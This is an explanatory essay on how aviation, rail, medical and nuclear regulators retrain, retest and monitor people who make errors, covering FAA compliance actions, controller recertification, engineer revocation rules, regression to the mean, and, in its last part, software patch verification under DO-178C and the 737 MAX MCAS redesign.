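One of the FAA's sample agreements is for a pilot with weak flight planning and fuel management. The pilot gets at least four hours of ground instruction, partly on the aircraft's fuel consumption charts. The agreement also requires at least four hours of flight training, which includes changing the route in flight and finding the nearest airport. The pilot must meet the standard for the private pilot's test.

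The guidance said a course should normally take no more than 21 days, and the agreement had to set a limit of 30 days. A pilot who needs longer may lack the basic qualification, and the FAA can then require a formal re-examination. The notice expired in 2016, when the FAA planned to move its contents into the inspectors' handbook. *FAA's Compliance Program* (Allen and Prater, 2019), a presentation by a lawyer at the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) and an FAA official, describes nearly the same terms, but the minimum ground or flight instruction had fallen from three hours to one. The programme continues, and the FAA reaffirmed it when it updated its enforcement order early this year, according to NATA's *FAA Updates Enforcement Policy, Focusing on Non-Compliant UAS Operations* (2026).

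A compliance action is not a finding of violation and does not appear in the pilot's record, whereas an enforcement action stays there for life. The FAA does keep internal records of compliance actions. AOPA's *Compliance Chronicles* reports that, under a schedule issued in May 2024, the FAA generally keeps new records for three years after closing the case, though records in its older system may last up to 30 years. This privacy means that an inspector may later treat a second deviation as a first, as can also happen when the FAA removes names from controllers' error reports.

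### The repeat rate below 1%

The FAA office that oversees pilots, mechanics and airlines took 5,450 compliance actions in fiscal year 2016, 6,926 in 2017, 6,866 in 2018 and 4,302 in the first nine months of fiscal 2019, according to a presentation by Allen and Prater. Legal enforcement actions fell from 1,771 in fiscal 2015 to 670 in 2018. Allen and Prater also report that fewer than 1% of individuals repeat the same type of deviation after a compliance or enforcement action.

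This figure can't show that training works. It combines pilots who had training with pilots who had a conversation or a suspension. It leaves out pilots who later break a different rule and those the FAA doesn't catch. The presentation doesn't give the length of the follow-up, and a repeat rate over six months means something different from one over five years.

A repeat rate below 1% may also be no better than the average for all pilots. The United States had roughly 600,000 pilots in 2018. Even if every compliance action that year had gone to a different pilot (some went to mechanics and companies), only about 1.1% of pilots would have received one, counting all types of deviation. If one type made up a tenth of the total, about 0.1% of pilots would have received a compliance action for it that year. Pilots who had already been through the programme could then repeat that deviation at a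 rate of 0.5% a year, five times the average, and the FAA could still report a rate below 1%. The higher rate would not prove that the training had failed, since pilots who fly often from busy airports have more opportunities to err.

*Aviation Safety* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had not evaluated whether the programme improved safety. Three of eight FAA offices had begun their own evaluations, and one was tracking repeat rates. Field offices and industry groups mostly supported their claims of success with anecdotes. GAO (2004) had already asked for an evaluation that would identify repeat violators.

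GAO closed its 2020 recommendation after the FAA showed in May 2025 that it had carried out annual internal assessments. One of the goals assessed is that people act to correct a breach once it is found. A pilot who takes the course meets that goal whether or not the course helps.

### Errors that would have stopped anyway

Suppose each of 1,000 controllers has a 10% chance of making a detected error in any given year. About 100 of them err in the first year. Their manager sends all 100 on a course, and about 90 have a clean second year. Without the course, each of the 100 would still have had a 10% chance of erring, so about 90 would have had a clean second year anyway. The manager could report a 90% success rate, but it would not show that the course helped.

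This is regression to the mean, in which an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even without intervention. The manager selected the 100 controllers because they had a bad year, so their next year will look better on average. About 10 controllers err in both years. They are 10% of those who took the course but only 1% of the workforce, so a repeat rate is hard to interpret unless its author says which group it is a percentage of.

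Real controllers also differ in how prone they are to error. Suppose instead that 900 of them have a 5% chance of an error each year and the other 100 have a 55% chance. Again about 100 err in the first year, 45 from the careful group and 55 from the error-prone one. With no training at all, about 45 × 0.05 + 55 × 0.55 ≈ 32 of these err again in the second year, and about 68 do not. An error is now a real warning sign, because more than half of those who made one come from a group that is only a tenth of the workforce. But since most still have a clean second year without help, a useless course could have an apparent success rate of 68% in this workforce and 90% in the first one.

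To measure the course's effect, the manager needs to compare controllers who took it with controllers who made similar errors and did not. Both groups should handle similar traffic for the same length of time, and their errors should be equally likely to be caught. The manager should assign controllers to the course at random, because supervisors would otherwise tend to pick the people who worry them most, and the course would look less effective than it is.

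Such a trial has to be large. If the course halves the chance of another error, from 10% to 5%, the manager needs about 430 controllers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. With 100 controllers erring each year, recruiting both groups would take almost nine years. Few managers would want to withhold training after a dangerous error, so a trial comparing two kinds of training, such as an online course and simulator sessions, would be easier to defend, though it could not show whether either was better than no training.

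### The 2003 audit of controllers

The FAA once accidentally had something like an untrained comparison group. Flight Safety Foundation's *Audit of ATC Operational Errors Prompts Call for Mandatory Remedial Training* (2003) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general reviewed 85 operational errors of moderate or high severity and found no related training for 18 of them. In one case, a controller who failed to sequence arriving aircraft properly made four errors in six minutes, two of them rated high severity. The supervisor reviewed the recordings with the controller and suggested improvements, but the controller received no formal training.

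The auditors wanted training to be mandatory after any error of moderate or high severity, and for anyone with more than one error. From the records, they thought training after a first error could sometimes have prevented later ones. That is plausible, but it is a judgement made in hindsight. The 18 errors could not have tested it, because there were too few of them and supervisors may have skipped training for the controllers they thought needed it least.

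Flight Safety Foundation also reports the auditors' finding that 191 of about 15,000 controllers had more than one error in fiscal year 2001. There were 1,194 errors that year. If each had involved one controller, chosen at random, about 45 controllers would have had two or more. On that assumption, controllers with repeat errors were about four times as common as chance would explain, because some controllers were more error-prone, worked harder positions, or both.

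However, the FAA kept individual error records for two and a half years, and the auditors also discussed repeat errors over that period. If the 191 had accumulated over that period at the same error rate, chance alone would have produced about 260, and there would be no sign of an error-prone group. The same number can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether retraining individuals is worthwhile, depending on the period it covers.

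Regression to the mean may have affected whole facilities too. Operational errors fell by 133 from fiscal 2001 to 2002, and three facilities accounted for 86 of that drop. FAA officials credited closer oversight. If they tightened oversight at those facilities because of an unusually bad year, some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

### What the studies of doctors show

*Optimising professional support for doctors who experience work performance issues* (2026) reports that about 6–12% of doctors have difficulties affecting their work at any one time. Yet *Implementing recommendations to optimise professional support in the medical workplace* (2025) reports that most research on helping people who struggle in medicine concerns students, with much less on practising doctors.

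The most useful recent review of remediation for practising doctors is *Optimising the delivery of remediation programmes for doctors* (Price, Wong and colleagues, 2021). It is a realist review, which examines what makes a programme work, for whom and in what circumstances, and does not calculate an average effect. The reviewers found limited evidence for any particular model of remediation. They concluded that programmes work when they develop the doctor's insight and motivation and then reinforce the change in behaviour. The review offers advice on designing a programme, but does not give a success rate that a hospital could use to estimate a doctor's chance of improving.

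In Quebec, the medical regulator can require practising doctors to complete clinical training, tutorials, reading and courses. *Remediation of learners struggling with communication skills*, a 2020 systematic review, reports that 70% of these retraining activities met their objectives, 15% partly met them and 13% failed, while the other 2% involved withdrawals or missing data. More than a quarter fell short, so a regulator should not let a doctor return just because they attended. The results don't cover what happened after the training, so they don't show how many of the successful doctors later made the same error.

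The same review covers a US programme for residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Each resident's plan listed the skills to improve, the remedy and the milestones for finishing, and 12 of 16 residents completed the programme successfully. Programmes differ in whom they admit and what they count as success, so a high completion rate may only mean that a programme took mild cases.

Some studies use the wrong comparison group. *Resident Performance on the Obstetrics and Gynecology In-Training Examination* describes a pilot at one institution in which five residents with low scores met monthly with a mentor. The researchers compared them with 13 residents who had scored higher. Even without mentoring, the low scorers would tend to improve the next year and the high scorers to slip. Maher, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the approach to medical remediation programmes*, report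 that 88% of final-year medical students who failed a clinical examination passed after remediation, but they compared these students with classmates who had passed the first time. To measure the effect of remediation, they would have needed a comparison group of students who failed and retook the examination without it.

The most encouraging figures come from programmes for doctors addicted to alcohol or drugs. *Getting back on track* (Weenink, Kool and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 38 studies of remediation and rehabilitation outcomes for health professionals, 19 of them on addiction programmes like these, according to *A systematic review of the efficacy, effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of workplace-based interventions*. In an evaluation of 16 programmes over five years, 81% of the physicians who completed treatment and returned to work under supervision stayed abstinent.

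The same outcomes can't be assumed for a surgeon with poor technique. Doctors in these programmes sign a binding contract and accept intensive random testing, which discourages relapse and catches it early, but no comparable test exists for poor judgement. Weenink and colleagues concluded that they could not validly compare outcomes between professions or between kinds of problem.

### When training is the wrong repair

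Patient-safety specialists have a more basic doubt about retraining. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, ranks remedies in an "action hierarchy", mainly by how little they rely on people to remember and pay attention. The National Patient Safety Foundation adopted the hierarchy in *RCA²* (2015), its guidelines on investigating medical harm. Under these guidelines, investigators should recommend at least one remedy from the top two levels.

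| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stronger | Changing the building or equipment so that the wrong action is impossible; simplifying the process; standardising equipment |
| Intermediate | More staff or less work; checklists; fewer distractions; better software; simulator training with regular refreshers |
| Weaker | Ordinary training; warnings; new written policies; double checks |

Ordinary training belongs at the bottom because people forget it and take it with them when they leave. Many people who err already knew the right procedure but failed to carry it out. At Sydney, the tower itself blocked part of a controller's view of the taxiways, a problem that training could not fix. The FAA makes the same point in its slides on the programme, quoting the design writer Don Norman: "Change the people without changing the system and the problems will continue."

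But some errors come from missing skill. A pilot who never learned to work the navigation unit needs to learn it, and redesigning the airport would not help. The hierarchy is a guide to choosing between remedies that all address the cause, and even a strong remedy won't help if it addresses the wrong one. The hierarchy also rests largely on engineering judgement, with little evidence from trials that compare the levels directly. A better display may also take a year to install, while someone has to decide about the controller this week.

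The substitution test from the investigation helps the employer decide whether to retrain the person. If colleagues would probably have made the same error, the employer should change the work or, if the whole group lacks the skill, train all of them. If colleagues would have avoided it, individual retraining is a reasonable first attempt.

Retraining has to be judged by its effect on the error itself or on something close to it. In 2002 the FAA completed a trial of memory training for controllers. Its officials said the training improved controllers' mental skills by 16.5% in six weeks, and participants felt it had helped their performance. Neither result shows that the controllers kept aircraft apart more reliably.

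Repeating an error after competent training is evidence that the cause lies elsewhere, and ordering more of the same training ignores that evidence. GAO cites an airline whose maintenance provider failed to complete required inspections for 20 months while FAA inspectors kept issuing compliance actions. The FAA's 2015 training guidance handled repeated errors better. A pilot took a standard course after a first runway incursion, such as entering a runway without clearance. If a pilot who had completed the course caused another incursion, the inspector had to decide whether repeating the course would help or whether to take legal action. The inspector should also check whether other pilots have made the same mistake at the same junction. If they have, the airport may need better signs.

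## Testing a person again and supervising the return

An instructor's certificate shows that a person finished a course and met its standard, but someone also has to check the person's work before they work alone again. Whether to announce that check in advance depends on the cause of the error. An announced check shows what a person can do, so it is enough for a controller who never learned a procedure and has to prove that they now know it. A train driver who knows the speed limit but ignores it will probably obey it while an examiner is in the cab. That driver needs an unannounced check, which comes closer to showing what a person normally does.

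### Putting a controller back on position

After an incident, a US Navy controller stays off duty until the officer who runs the facility has judged whether the controller was probably involved. A controller who did not cause or contribute to the incident goes back to work. A controller who was responsible must review the incident in detail with the facility, then work the position under evaluation so that the evaluator can see whether more training is necessary. Any retraining concentrates on the weakness that the investigation found. To be recertified, the controller must then show at least the skill that the position's original check-out required.

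The original standard is a sensible minimum, because nobody should work a position below the level needed to qualify for it. But the controller had already met that standard before making the error, so meeting it again shows only that they are back at that level. Most of the new evidence has to come from the work on the specific weakness.

Order JO 3120.4S (FAA, 2024) covers civilian air traffic controllers in the United States. Controllers certify separately on each position, such as ground control or a radar sector. A supervisor who finds a lasting weakness can assign "skill development training" while the controller stays certified, then watch the controller work to assess the result. If the facility withdraws the certification because of the weakness, the controller needs remedial training and a new skill check.

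The supervisor must describe the weakness in writing, using the list of tasks on which the FAA evaluates trainees, and must tailor the training to that weakness. The training can include simulation and work with live traffic. During live training, an instructor plugs into the same position and is responsible for it. The live hours cannot exceed the position's "target time", the most hours a newcomer with no experience would get to qualify. Each facility sets its own target times and its own minimum times for recertification.

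In the skill check, the controller has to perform satisfactorily under direct monitoring "during normal workload conditions". The order gives more detail on skill checks for trainees. The supervisor tells the trainee beforehand that the session is a skill check, rates every applicable task, and can use questions or a simulator for tasks that did not come up. The supervisor also has to consider how the trainee did in earlier sessions, so the result depends less on one good or bad hour.

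A normal workload is a fair test of general competence, but the situation in which the controller made the error may be too rare to come up in a normal hour. To find out whether the controller can now handle that situation, the facility should recreate it in a simulator.

Most single errors do not lead to retesting or a supervised return. The FAA's *Individual Performance Management (IPM) for Operational Personnel* (2012), the order on supervising controllers' performance, states that a decision to train someone "should not be based on a single snapshot, event or reported occurrence". The supervisor needs documentation of earlier discussions about the same weakness. In 2003, by contrast, the inspector general's auditors had called for mandatory training after any error of moderate or high severity.

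The later rule is easier to defend statistically, since one error is weak evidence of a lasting weakness. But it works only if supervisors watch their controllers. Where they don't, a controller who lacks a skill may make several errors before anyone has the documentation to act.

The FAA also requires retraining for controllers who have been away from a position too long to remain current on it, even if they made no error. In the first 30 days after a controller loses currency, a supervisor can recertify the controller without training. After 30 days, the controller gets live training of up to half the target time. From 120 days, the limit rises to the full target time, and classroom and simulator training become compulsory. A manager who keeps a controller off position through a long investigation may therefore create a need for retraining that is unrelated to the error.

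### Errors that controllers report themselves

Different rules apply when a controller reports the error through the FAA's confidential programme for air traffic staff. A committee with one member each from management, the union and the FAA's safety oversight office reviews each report and decides by consensus.

*Embracing Skill Enhancement* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes the protections in the edition of the order that took effect in 2012. Managers could not decertify or discipline a controller over an event if the committee had accepted a report covering it. They could run a skill check over such an event only as part of a formal review of it or with the committee's approval. The committee could recommend training, and a controller who failed to complete it to the satisfaction of every member lost the protection.

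The current edition, the FAA's *Voluntary Safety Reporting Programs* (2021), requires the committee to meet at least once a month and lets it meet sooner for urgent reports. Someone has to decide about the controller's next shift before the committee meets, so the FAA has a "safety check". After a serious event, the controller can request this undocumented period of observation, or the manager can require it. Its stated goal is to confirm the controller's "self-confidence in his or her ability" to do the job. Under the 2012 edition, a manager who saw a reason during the check to keep the controller off normal duties had to take it to the committee.

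Confidence is a poor measure of competence, since a badly shaken controller may still be able to do the job and a calm one may make the same error next week. Checking a controller's confidence also leaves no record to compare with later performance. It is still useful for deciding whether the controller should work the next few hours, but it can't show that a weakness has gone.

Some managers disliked these limits. Rosenkrans quotes David Conley, then president of the FAA Managers Association, who told Congress in 2011 about a new controller involved in a loss of separation nine days after certifying on a first position. The manager asked for training immediately. The committee could not agree on what had happened and refused the request, so the controller got no training. Joseph Texeira, an FAA safety official, responded to such complaints by saying that the committees did support managers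 who investigated carefully and could name the skills that needed work.

Conley's case shows a drawback of the programme, because a controller went back to work without a test or a repair. But the programme also lets the FAA learn about errors that controllers might otherwise hide, which matters more in towers than in centres with automatic detection.

### Train drivers

American railroads certify their own train drivers, called locomotive engineers, under federal rules. Section 240.117 of the current rules, published online in the government's eCFR, requires a railroad to revoke a driver's certification for certain violations, including passing a stop signal, exceeding the speed limit by at least 10 miles per hour, and entering a main track without authority. The length of the revocation depends on how many incidents the driver has had.

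| Incidents | Revocation | Earliest return |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 days | After 15 days |
| Two within 24 months | 180 days | After 90 days |
| Three within 36 months | One year | After six months |
| Four within 36 months | Three years | No early return |

To return early, a driver must have served at least half the period and completed any training that the railroad required. A designated supervisor must also have evaluated the driver and found the remedial training adequate. Drivers who lost their certification over alcohol or drugs on duty cannot return early.

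The rule therefore mixes punishment with proof of competence. Section 240.117 requires the supervisor's evaluation only for an early return. A driver who waits out the full 180 days does not need one under that section, even though that driver has been away from the controls twice as long as one who returns at the earliest date. The FAA's currency rules treat a long absence as a reason for more training. A better rule would require an evaluation of every returning driver and let the result affect how long the revocation lasts.

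Fixed suspensions have advantages. Drivers know the penalty in advance, and a short-staffed railroad cannot quietly cut it to a weekend. The penalty may also deter people tempted to speed. But a driver who misread a signal did not choose to, and a 30-day suspension will not make the signal easier to see.

A supervisor or instructor who is monitoring a driver and fails to take appropriate action to prevent one of these violations also loses certification. Warning the driver can be enough. The rule exempts supervisors who are running a compliance test, since they have to let the driver make the mistake.

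These compliance tests are the most useful part of the system for judging a return. A railroad can set a signal to something less favourable than "clear" without telling the driver, then see whether the driver responds correctly. Each working driver gets at least one unannounced test and one observed run a year. A violation during a properly conducted test counts toward revocation just as one in normal operation does. Drivers who return to driving after other work must have both checks within 30 days. That rule does not mention revocation, but the same two checks would suit a driver returning after one.

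The Federal Railroad Administration's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers* (2026) now requires a railroad's decision to revoke an engineer's certification to include findings of fact and the basis for them. The agency wanted to make the process fairer and more transparent, and unions supported the change. The change should also help with retraining, because an instructor who knows which signal the engineer passed, and in what circumstances, can recreate the situation in a simulator.

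### Follow-up tests for alcohol and drugs

The most complete system of monitoring after a return to duty covers transport workers who break alcohol or drug rules. The US Department of Transportation sets out the testing procedures in 49 CFR Part 40, and the railroad regulations in the eCFR show how the process works for train drivers.

Before returning, the driver sees a substance abuse professional, who decides what counselling or treatment is necessary. The driver has to complete it, then pass a drug test and an alcohol test with a concentration below 0.02. After returning, the driver has to continue any treatment the professional considers necessary and take unannounced follow-up tests for up to 60 months, including at least six alcohol tests and six drug tests in the first 12 months.

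This process separates clearance from monitoring. A clean test on the day of return shows only that the driver is sober that day, so the rule also requires a minimum number of later checks and sets a date by which they must end. The driver can't prepare for these checks, and each one measures the problem directly.

Even so, six tests a year can miss a lot of drug use. Suppose a driver takes a drug once a month and each use shows up in a test for three days. A test on a random day has about a 10% chance of catching the driver, and six tests have about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47). More than half of such drivers would go undetected in the first year. The tests probably do more to deter drug use than to detect it, and they can deter it only if the dates stay secret.

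The threat of an unannounced check works by influencing people's choices, so it is unlikely to help much when a controller forgets an aircraft despite trying to remember it. For this kind of error, unannounced checks are useful for the evidence they provide.

### Pilots, reactor operators and doctors

Under section 44709 of title 49 of the US Code, the FAA can re-examine a pilot at any time if it has reason to doubt the pilot's competence. It does not have to prove that the pilot broke a rule. The examiner concentrates on the skills in question, and a pilot who fails or refuses can lose the certificate. The section also affects air traffic staff who report their errors to a confidential system run by NASA. NATCA's *SAT Handout* (2023), training material from the controllers' union, explains that the system's protection from discipline does not cover events that reveal a lack of qualification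 or competence under section 44709.

Airline pilots take regular proficiency checks. If a pilot gets a manoeuvre wrong, the examiner may instruct the pilot on the spot and allow a second attempt. A pilot who fails again cannot fly for the airline until passing a check. Success on an immediate second attempt is weak evidence of lasting skill, because the pilot has just been told what to do. A retest some weeks later would provide stronger evidence.

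US airlines must also search their training and checking records for pilots with repeated deficiencies, give those pilots remedial training and track them. Without tracking, a pilot who fails something at every check and passes on the second try would look the same in the records as one who never fails.

Operators at US nuclear power plants take regular requalification exams, which include emergencies in a simulator. An operator who fails stops licensed duties, trains on the weak areas and passes a retest before returning. The simulator is essential because a reactor operator may go a whole career without a serious accident. A month of supervised shifts would show that the operator can run a plant under normal conditions, which was probably never in doubt. The retest should use a new scenario, since an operator who repeats the old one may remember the answer.

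Surgeons and other hospital doctors are easier to observe in ordinary work. When a US hospital has doubts about a doctor, it can begin a focused professional practice evaluation, a period of close review of the doctor's cases. A colleague may watch operations, read patients' records or compare results. The hospital decides how many cases to review, and the right number depends on the failing. Cohen's poor record-keeping would have shown in almost any patient's notes, so a colleague could have judged it from ten cases, but ten good operations are very little evidence against a fault in technique that injures one patient in a hundred. The reviewer should take the doctor's next ten suitable cases in order, because a doctor who is free to choose will naturally avoid the difficult ones.

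### Choosing between the designs

All of these systems use one or more of four designs.

| Design | Example | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time served | A train driver's 30-day revocation | The violation had a cost | Whether the person can do the work |
| Test passed | A controller's skill check | The person can do the work when expecting a test | What the person does on an ordinary day |
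| Cases observed | Review of a surgeon's next ten operations | How the person does real work under observation | How the person handles situations that did not come up |
| Continuing checks | Unannounced drug tests | Whether the improvement lasts | Anything that the checks do not measure |

Time away from duty is the weakest evidence that someone is fit to return, because it passes whether or not they have improved. It can be justified as a penalty or as time to recover from an illness, but it should not replace a test.

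The best way to test and supervise a returning person depends on the cause of the error. If the person lacked a skill, the employer should first test that skill, then observe the person on real cases to check that it carries over to the work. If the person broke a rule on purpose, a knowledge test won't show whether they will follow it next time, so the employer needs unannounced checks. Someone returning from illness or addiction needs medical clearance and continuing checks, since the condition can come back.

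Momentary lapses are the hardest errors to test for. Someone who makes a particular mistake once a year will nearly always pass a test for it, even if they are going to make it again next month. The employer would do better to change the work so that the same lapse does less harm.

### Watching the work after the return

Quality assurance after a return means checking samples of the person's ordinary work. The employer has to decide who chooses the samples, who reviews them and when the checking stops.

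According to NATCA's handout, FAA facilities sample controllers' work for quality control without recording whose work it is, and they cannot use the results to start action against an individual. To assess one controller, a supervisor must use a separate process, which is available only for an ongoing weakness that is already documented. The supervisor can then watch the controller live or replay recordings, and must include the replay or voice recording in the discussion if the equipment allows it.

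This separation makes the general samples more representative, because controllers have less reason to behave differently when they know nobody will trace the results to them. It also means the general samples can't be used to follow up a returning controller. The controller's own supervisor does most of that. Under the FAA's order on performance, supervisors should observe their staff every day, discuss what they see within 10 days, and check that any remedy is working. The order sets no number of observations for a returning controller and no date on which special attention ends.

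Little of the detailed evidence from a controller's recertification survives. Under the FAA's training order, the facility discards the evaluation reports once it signs off the recertification. The entry for the remedial training may not mention the reported event, and the facility can delete the entry after five years. These rules protect controllers from being judged on one error for their whole career but, like the FAA's other privacy rules, they can hide a repeated weakness.

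Someone other than the returning person should choose which work to review. Part of the sample should be random, to catch new problems, and part should come from situations like the one that caused the error. The reviewer should not be the instructor who certified the person as ready, since a poor result would reflect on the instructor too. Where recordings exist, the employer can mix the person's work with that of colleagues and hide the names, so that the reviewer judges everyone by the same standard.

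Most rules end monitoring after a fixed time, which is easy to administer. It is better to end it after the person has had to handle a set number of situations of the kind that went wrong before, because a month in a quiet control tower may contain fewer conflicts between aircraft than one afternoon in a busy one. A time limit is still useful as a backstop, so that someone who rarely faces such situations does not stay under review for years.

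### A worked example

The controller and all the hours, error rates and pass marks in this example are invented. The general sequence from decertification to recertification comes from the FAA's order.

A radar controller tells a pilot to descend to 6,000 feet. The pilot reads back 5,000 feet and the controller does not notice. The aircraft passes two miles from another at that altitude, though the rules require three. A warning sounds, the controller turns one aircraft away, and a supervisor relieves her a few minutes later.

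The supervisor had already discussed missed readbacks with her twice in four months and documented both discussions, and a short course had not solved the problem. Recordings show that she misses about one wrong readback in four, while her colleagues miss about one in twenty. Her colleagues would probably have caught this one, so it makes sense to retrain her individually.

The facility decertifies her because of the documented pattern, of which the loss of separation is only the latest part. It also keeps her off every other position with a radio, since she could miss a readback on any of them. If she had filed a voluntary report and the committee had accepted it, the facility might have had to rely on a safety check instead while the committee considered training.

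| Step | Time | Question at the end | Basis in the FAA's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief and review of recordings | 3 days | Is this a lasting weakness? | None; facility's choice |
| Written description and training plan | 1 day | Does the plan address missed readbacks? | Written description required |
| Simulator training and test | 8 hours | Did she miss two or fewer of 20 wrong readbacks? | Simulation allowed |
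| Live traffic with an instructor | 24 hours | Is she ready for the skill check? | Allowed up to the target time, here 120 hours |
| Skill check | 2 hours | Was her work satisfactory at normal workload? | Required |
| Working alone, with recordings reviewed | About 33 hours of recordings | Did she miss two or fewer of 20 wrong readbacks? | None; facility's choice |

The recordings show that she misses errors when she types while a pilot is reading back an instruction, so the simulator training teaches her to stop typing then. In the final test, the instructor includes 20 wrong readbacks among many correct ones, and she passes if she misses two or fewer. A controller as good as her colleagues would pass about 92% of the time. If the training had not helped and she still missed one in four, she would have about a 9% chance of passing. If the instructor required a perfect score, almost two-thirds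 of her competent colleagues would fail too.

If she fails, she gets more simulator practice instead of moving on to live traffic. She passes, then spends 24 hours working real aircraft beside an instructor who can take over at any moment. The supervisor then conducts the skill check in two one-hour sessions.

The skill check alone would have been a poor test of her weakness. If she gives 60 instructions an hour and pilots read back one in a hundred wrongly, she has about a 30% chance of hearing no wrong readback in two hours (0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30). The check can show that her separation, phrasing and planning are still sound after the time away, but most of the evidence on readbacks has to come from the simulator test. She performs every task satisfactorily, and the supervisor recertifies her. If she had failed, the next steps would have depended on the union's agreement with the FAA.

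She now works alone. The simulator test had one weakness, which is that she knew it was about readbacks and was listening for mistakes. The facility therefore also wants to see how she handles 20 wrong readbacks in ordinary traffic. At one in a hundred, these will take about 2,000 instructions, or 33 hours of recordings. A second supervisor reviews three hours a week, chosen at random, for about 11 weeks. (The facility and the union would first have to agree that this kind of review is allowed, because the FAA permits individual assessments only for an ongoing weakness.)

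Under a rule set before she returns, she is withdrawn again if she misses a third wrong readback in the sample or has another loss of separation with the same cause. If neither has happened by the time she has received 20 wrong readbacks, the special review ends and she goes back to ordinary supervision.

If she reaches the trigger, she comes off the position again. She has already shown in the simulator that she can catch wrong readbacks, so the facility should look for what differs on a real shift, such as heavier traffic, a noisy frequency or fatigue.

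## Patching conventional software and approving it again

Programmers who patch a program have to check much more than the repair itself, because other parts of the program may rely on the behaviour they changed, even if that behaviour was wrong. By contrast, a controller who learns to stop typing during readbacks will probably keep aircraft apart as well as she did before.

### A small change and what depends on it

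Suppose a train's computer runs these four functions (the program is invented):

```
speed()    give the wheel speed in km/h, rounded down
alarm()    sound if speed() is above the limit
doors()    unlock if speed() is 0 and the train is at a platform
display()  show speed() to the driver
```

A trackside detector records the train at 80.9 km/h where the limit is 80, but the alarm on board stayed silent.

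Engineers first reproduce the failure. They feed 80.9 into the same version of the software, and the alarm does not sound until they raise the figure to 81. They trace the fault to the speed function, which rounds 80.9 down to 80, and 80 is not above the limit. A programmer removes the rounding.

The engineers then do a change impact analysis to work out what else the change can affect. They search for everything that uses the speed function and check what each part will do with a number that is no longer whole.

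| Part | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Silent until 81 km/h | Sounds at anything above 80 km/h |
| Doors | Unlock below 1 km/h | Unlock only at exactly 0, so a sensor that reads 0.1 at a standstill keeps them locked |
| Display | Shows "80" | Shows "80.9", which may not fit the space |

The patch would fix the alarm but could trap passengers, so the programmer restores the rounding and has the alarm read the wheel speed directly. Only the alarm now behaves differently, which leaves less to check. But the program now contains two figures for the train's speed, which a later programmer might confuse. The analysis also showed that the doors can unlock while the train is still creeping forward. That may need fixing too, but as a separate change with its own analysis.

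Next, the engineers test the fix at 80.9 and just above and below the limit. If the failure had been intermittent, as with the Therac-25, they would also have to calculate how many clean runs to require. They then run regression tests to check that the fix has not broken anything that worked before. The doors should still open at a platform, and the display should still show whole numbers.

Regression tests cover only what someone thought to test. If the test bench sends a speed of exactly zero whenever the simulated train stops, even the first patch will pass the door test, and the problem will appear only with a real sensor. The impact analysis gives the testers a reason to try a speed of 0.1.

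Finally, an engineer who did not write the patch reviews the change, the analysis and the results, and the company approves a numbered version. The approval covers only that version. If somebody later corrects even one line, that creates a new version, and someone has to decide what evidence it needs. The railway may install the approved version on a few trains before the rest.

### How DO-178C sets the amount of evidence

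The main standard for software on airliners is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. The evidence it requires depends on the worst outcome a software failure could cause.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition shown to affect its decision |
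| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 69 | Every decision tested both ways |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

The train's doors illustrate the last column. They should unlock only if the train has stopped and is at a platform. An engineer could test both outcomes with a stopped train at a platform and a moving train at a platform, but a program that ignored the platform would pass both tests. Level A also requires a test with a stopped train away from a platform, where the faulty program would unlock the doors.

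Under DO-178C, a developer who changes approved software first checks whether the aircraft's safety assessment still holds, since a change can make a failure more dangerous and so raise the software's level. Engineers then look for the affected area by following the links from each requirement to its code and tests, tracing which parts read a changed value, and checking whether functions now run in a different order or take longer. The developer must verify everything in that area again to the standard for its level, so a one-line patch to Level A software can need more evidence than a new Level D program.

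This evidence mostly shows that the code meets its requirements. It is much weaker evidence that the requirements are right, and the problem with the 737 MAX was that its software requirements were wrong.

### What MCAS did

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), this made the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing solved the problem with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so that the pilot had to pull harder. MCAS operated only in manual flight with the flaps up and should never have activated in normal flying.

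The FAA's summary of its review (2020) describes how the design failed. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilot could counter this with an electric switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser further, regardless of its current position. After several rounds, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

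On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Mechanics had fitted the aircraft with a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor. The same problem had occurred on its previous flight, but that crew cut off power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded from this that an average crew could diagnose and handle the problem without warning. On November 7 it ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure, and it told Boeing to work on the software. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the type three days later.

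The FAA had evidence from two crews that faced the same fault, and only one had saved the aircraft. That was a poor basis for a conclusion about the average crew. The procedure also addressed the pilots' response, although the defect was in the machine.

### What the new software changed

Boeing changed how MCAS worked because airlines could not fly with it permanently off. Without MCAS or something comparable, the aircraft would not meet the rules on control forces.

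The new software compares the two sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. Boeing needed a threshold large enough to allow for normal differences between sensors on opposite sides of the nose, but small enough to catch a bad reading. When the sensors roughly agree, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the two current readings and its previous result. This reduces the effect of a sensor whose reading swings up and down.

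MCAS can now activate only once each time the aircraft enters a high angle of attack, and the pilot's switch no longer resets it. It also can no longer move the stabiliser too far for the pilot to control the aircraft with the column alone. Comparing the two angle-of-attack sensors should prevent a false activation, and these two limits make one survivable if the comparison fails.

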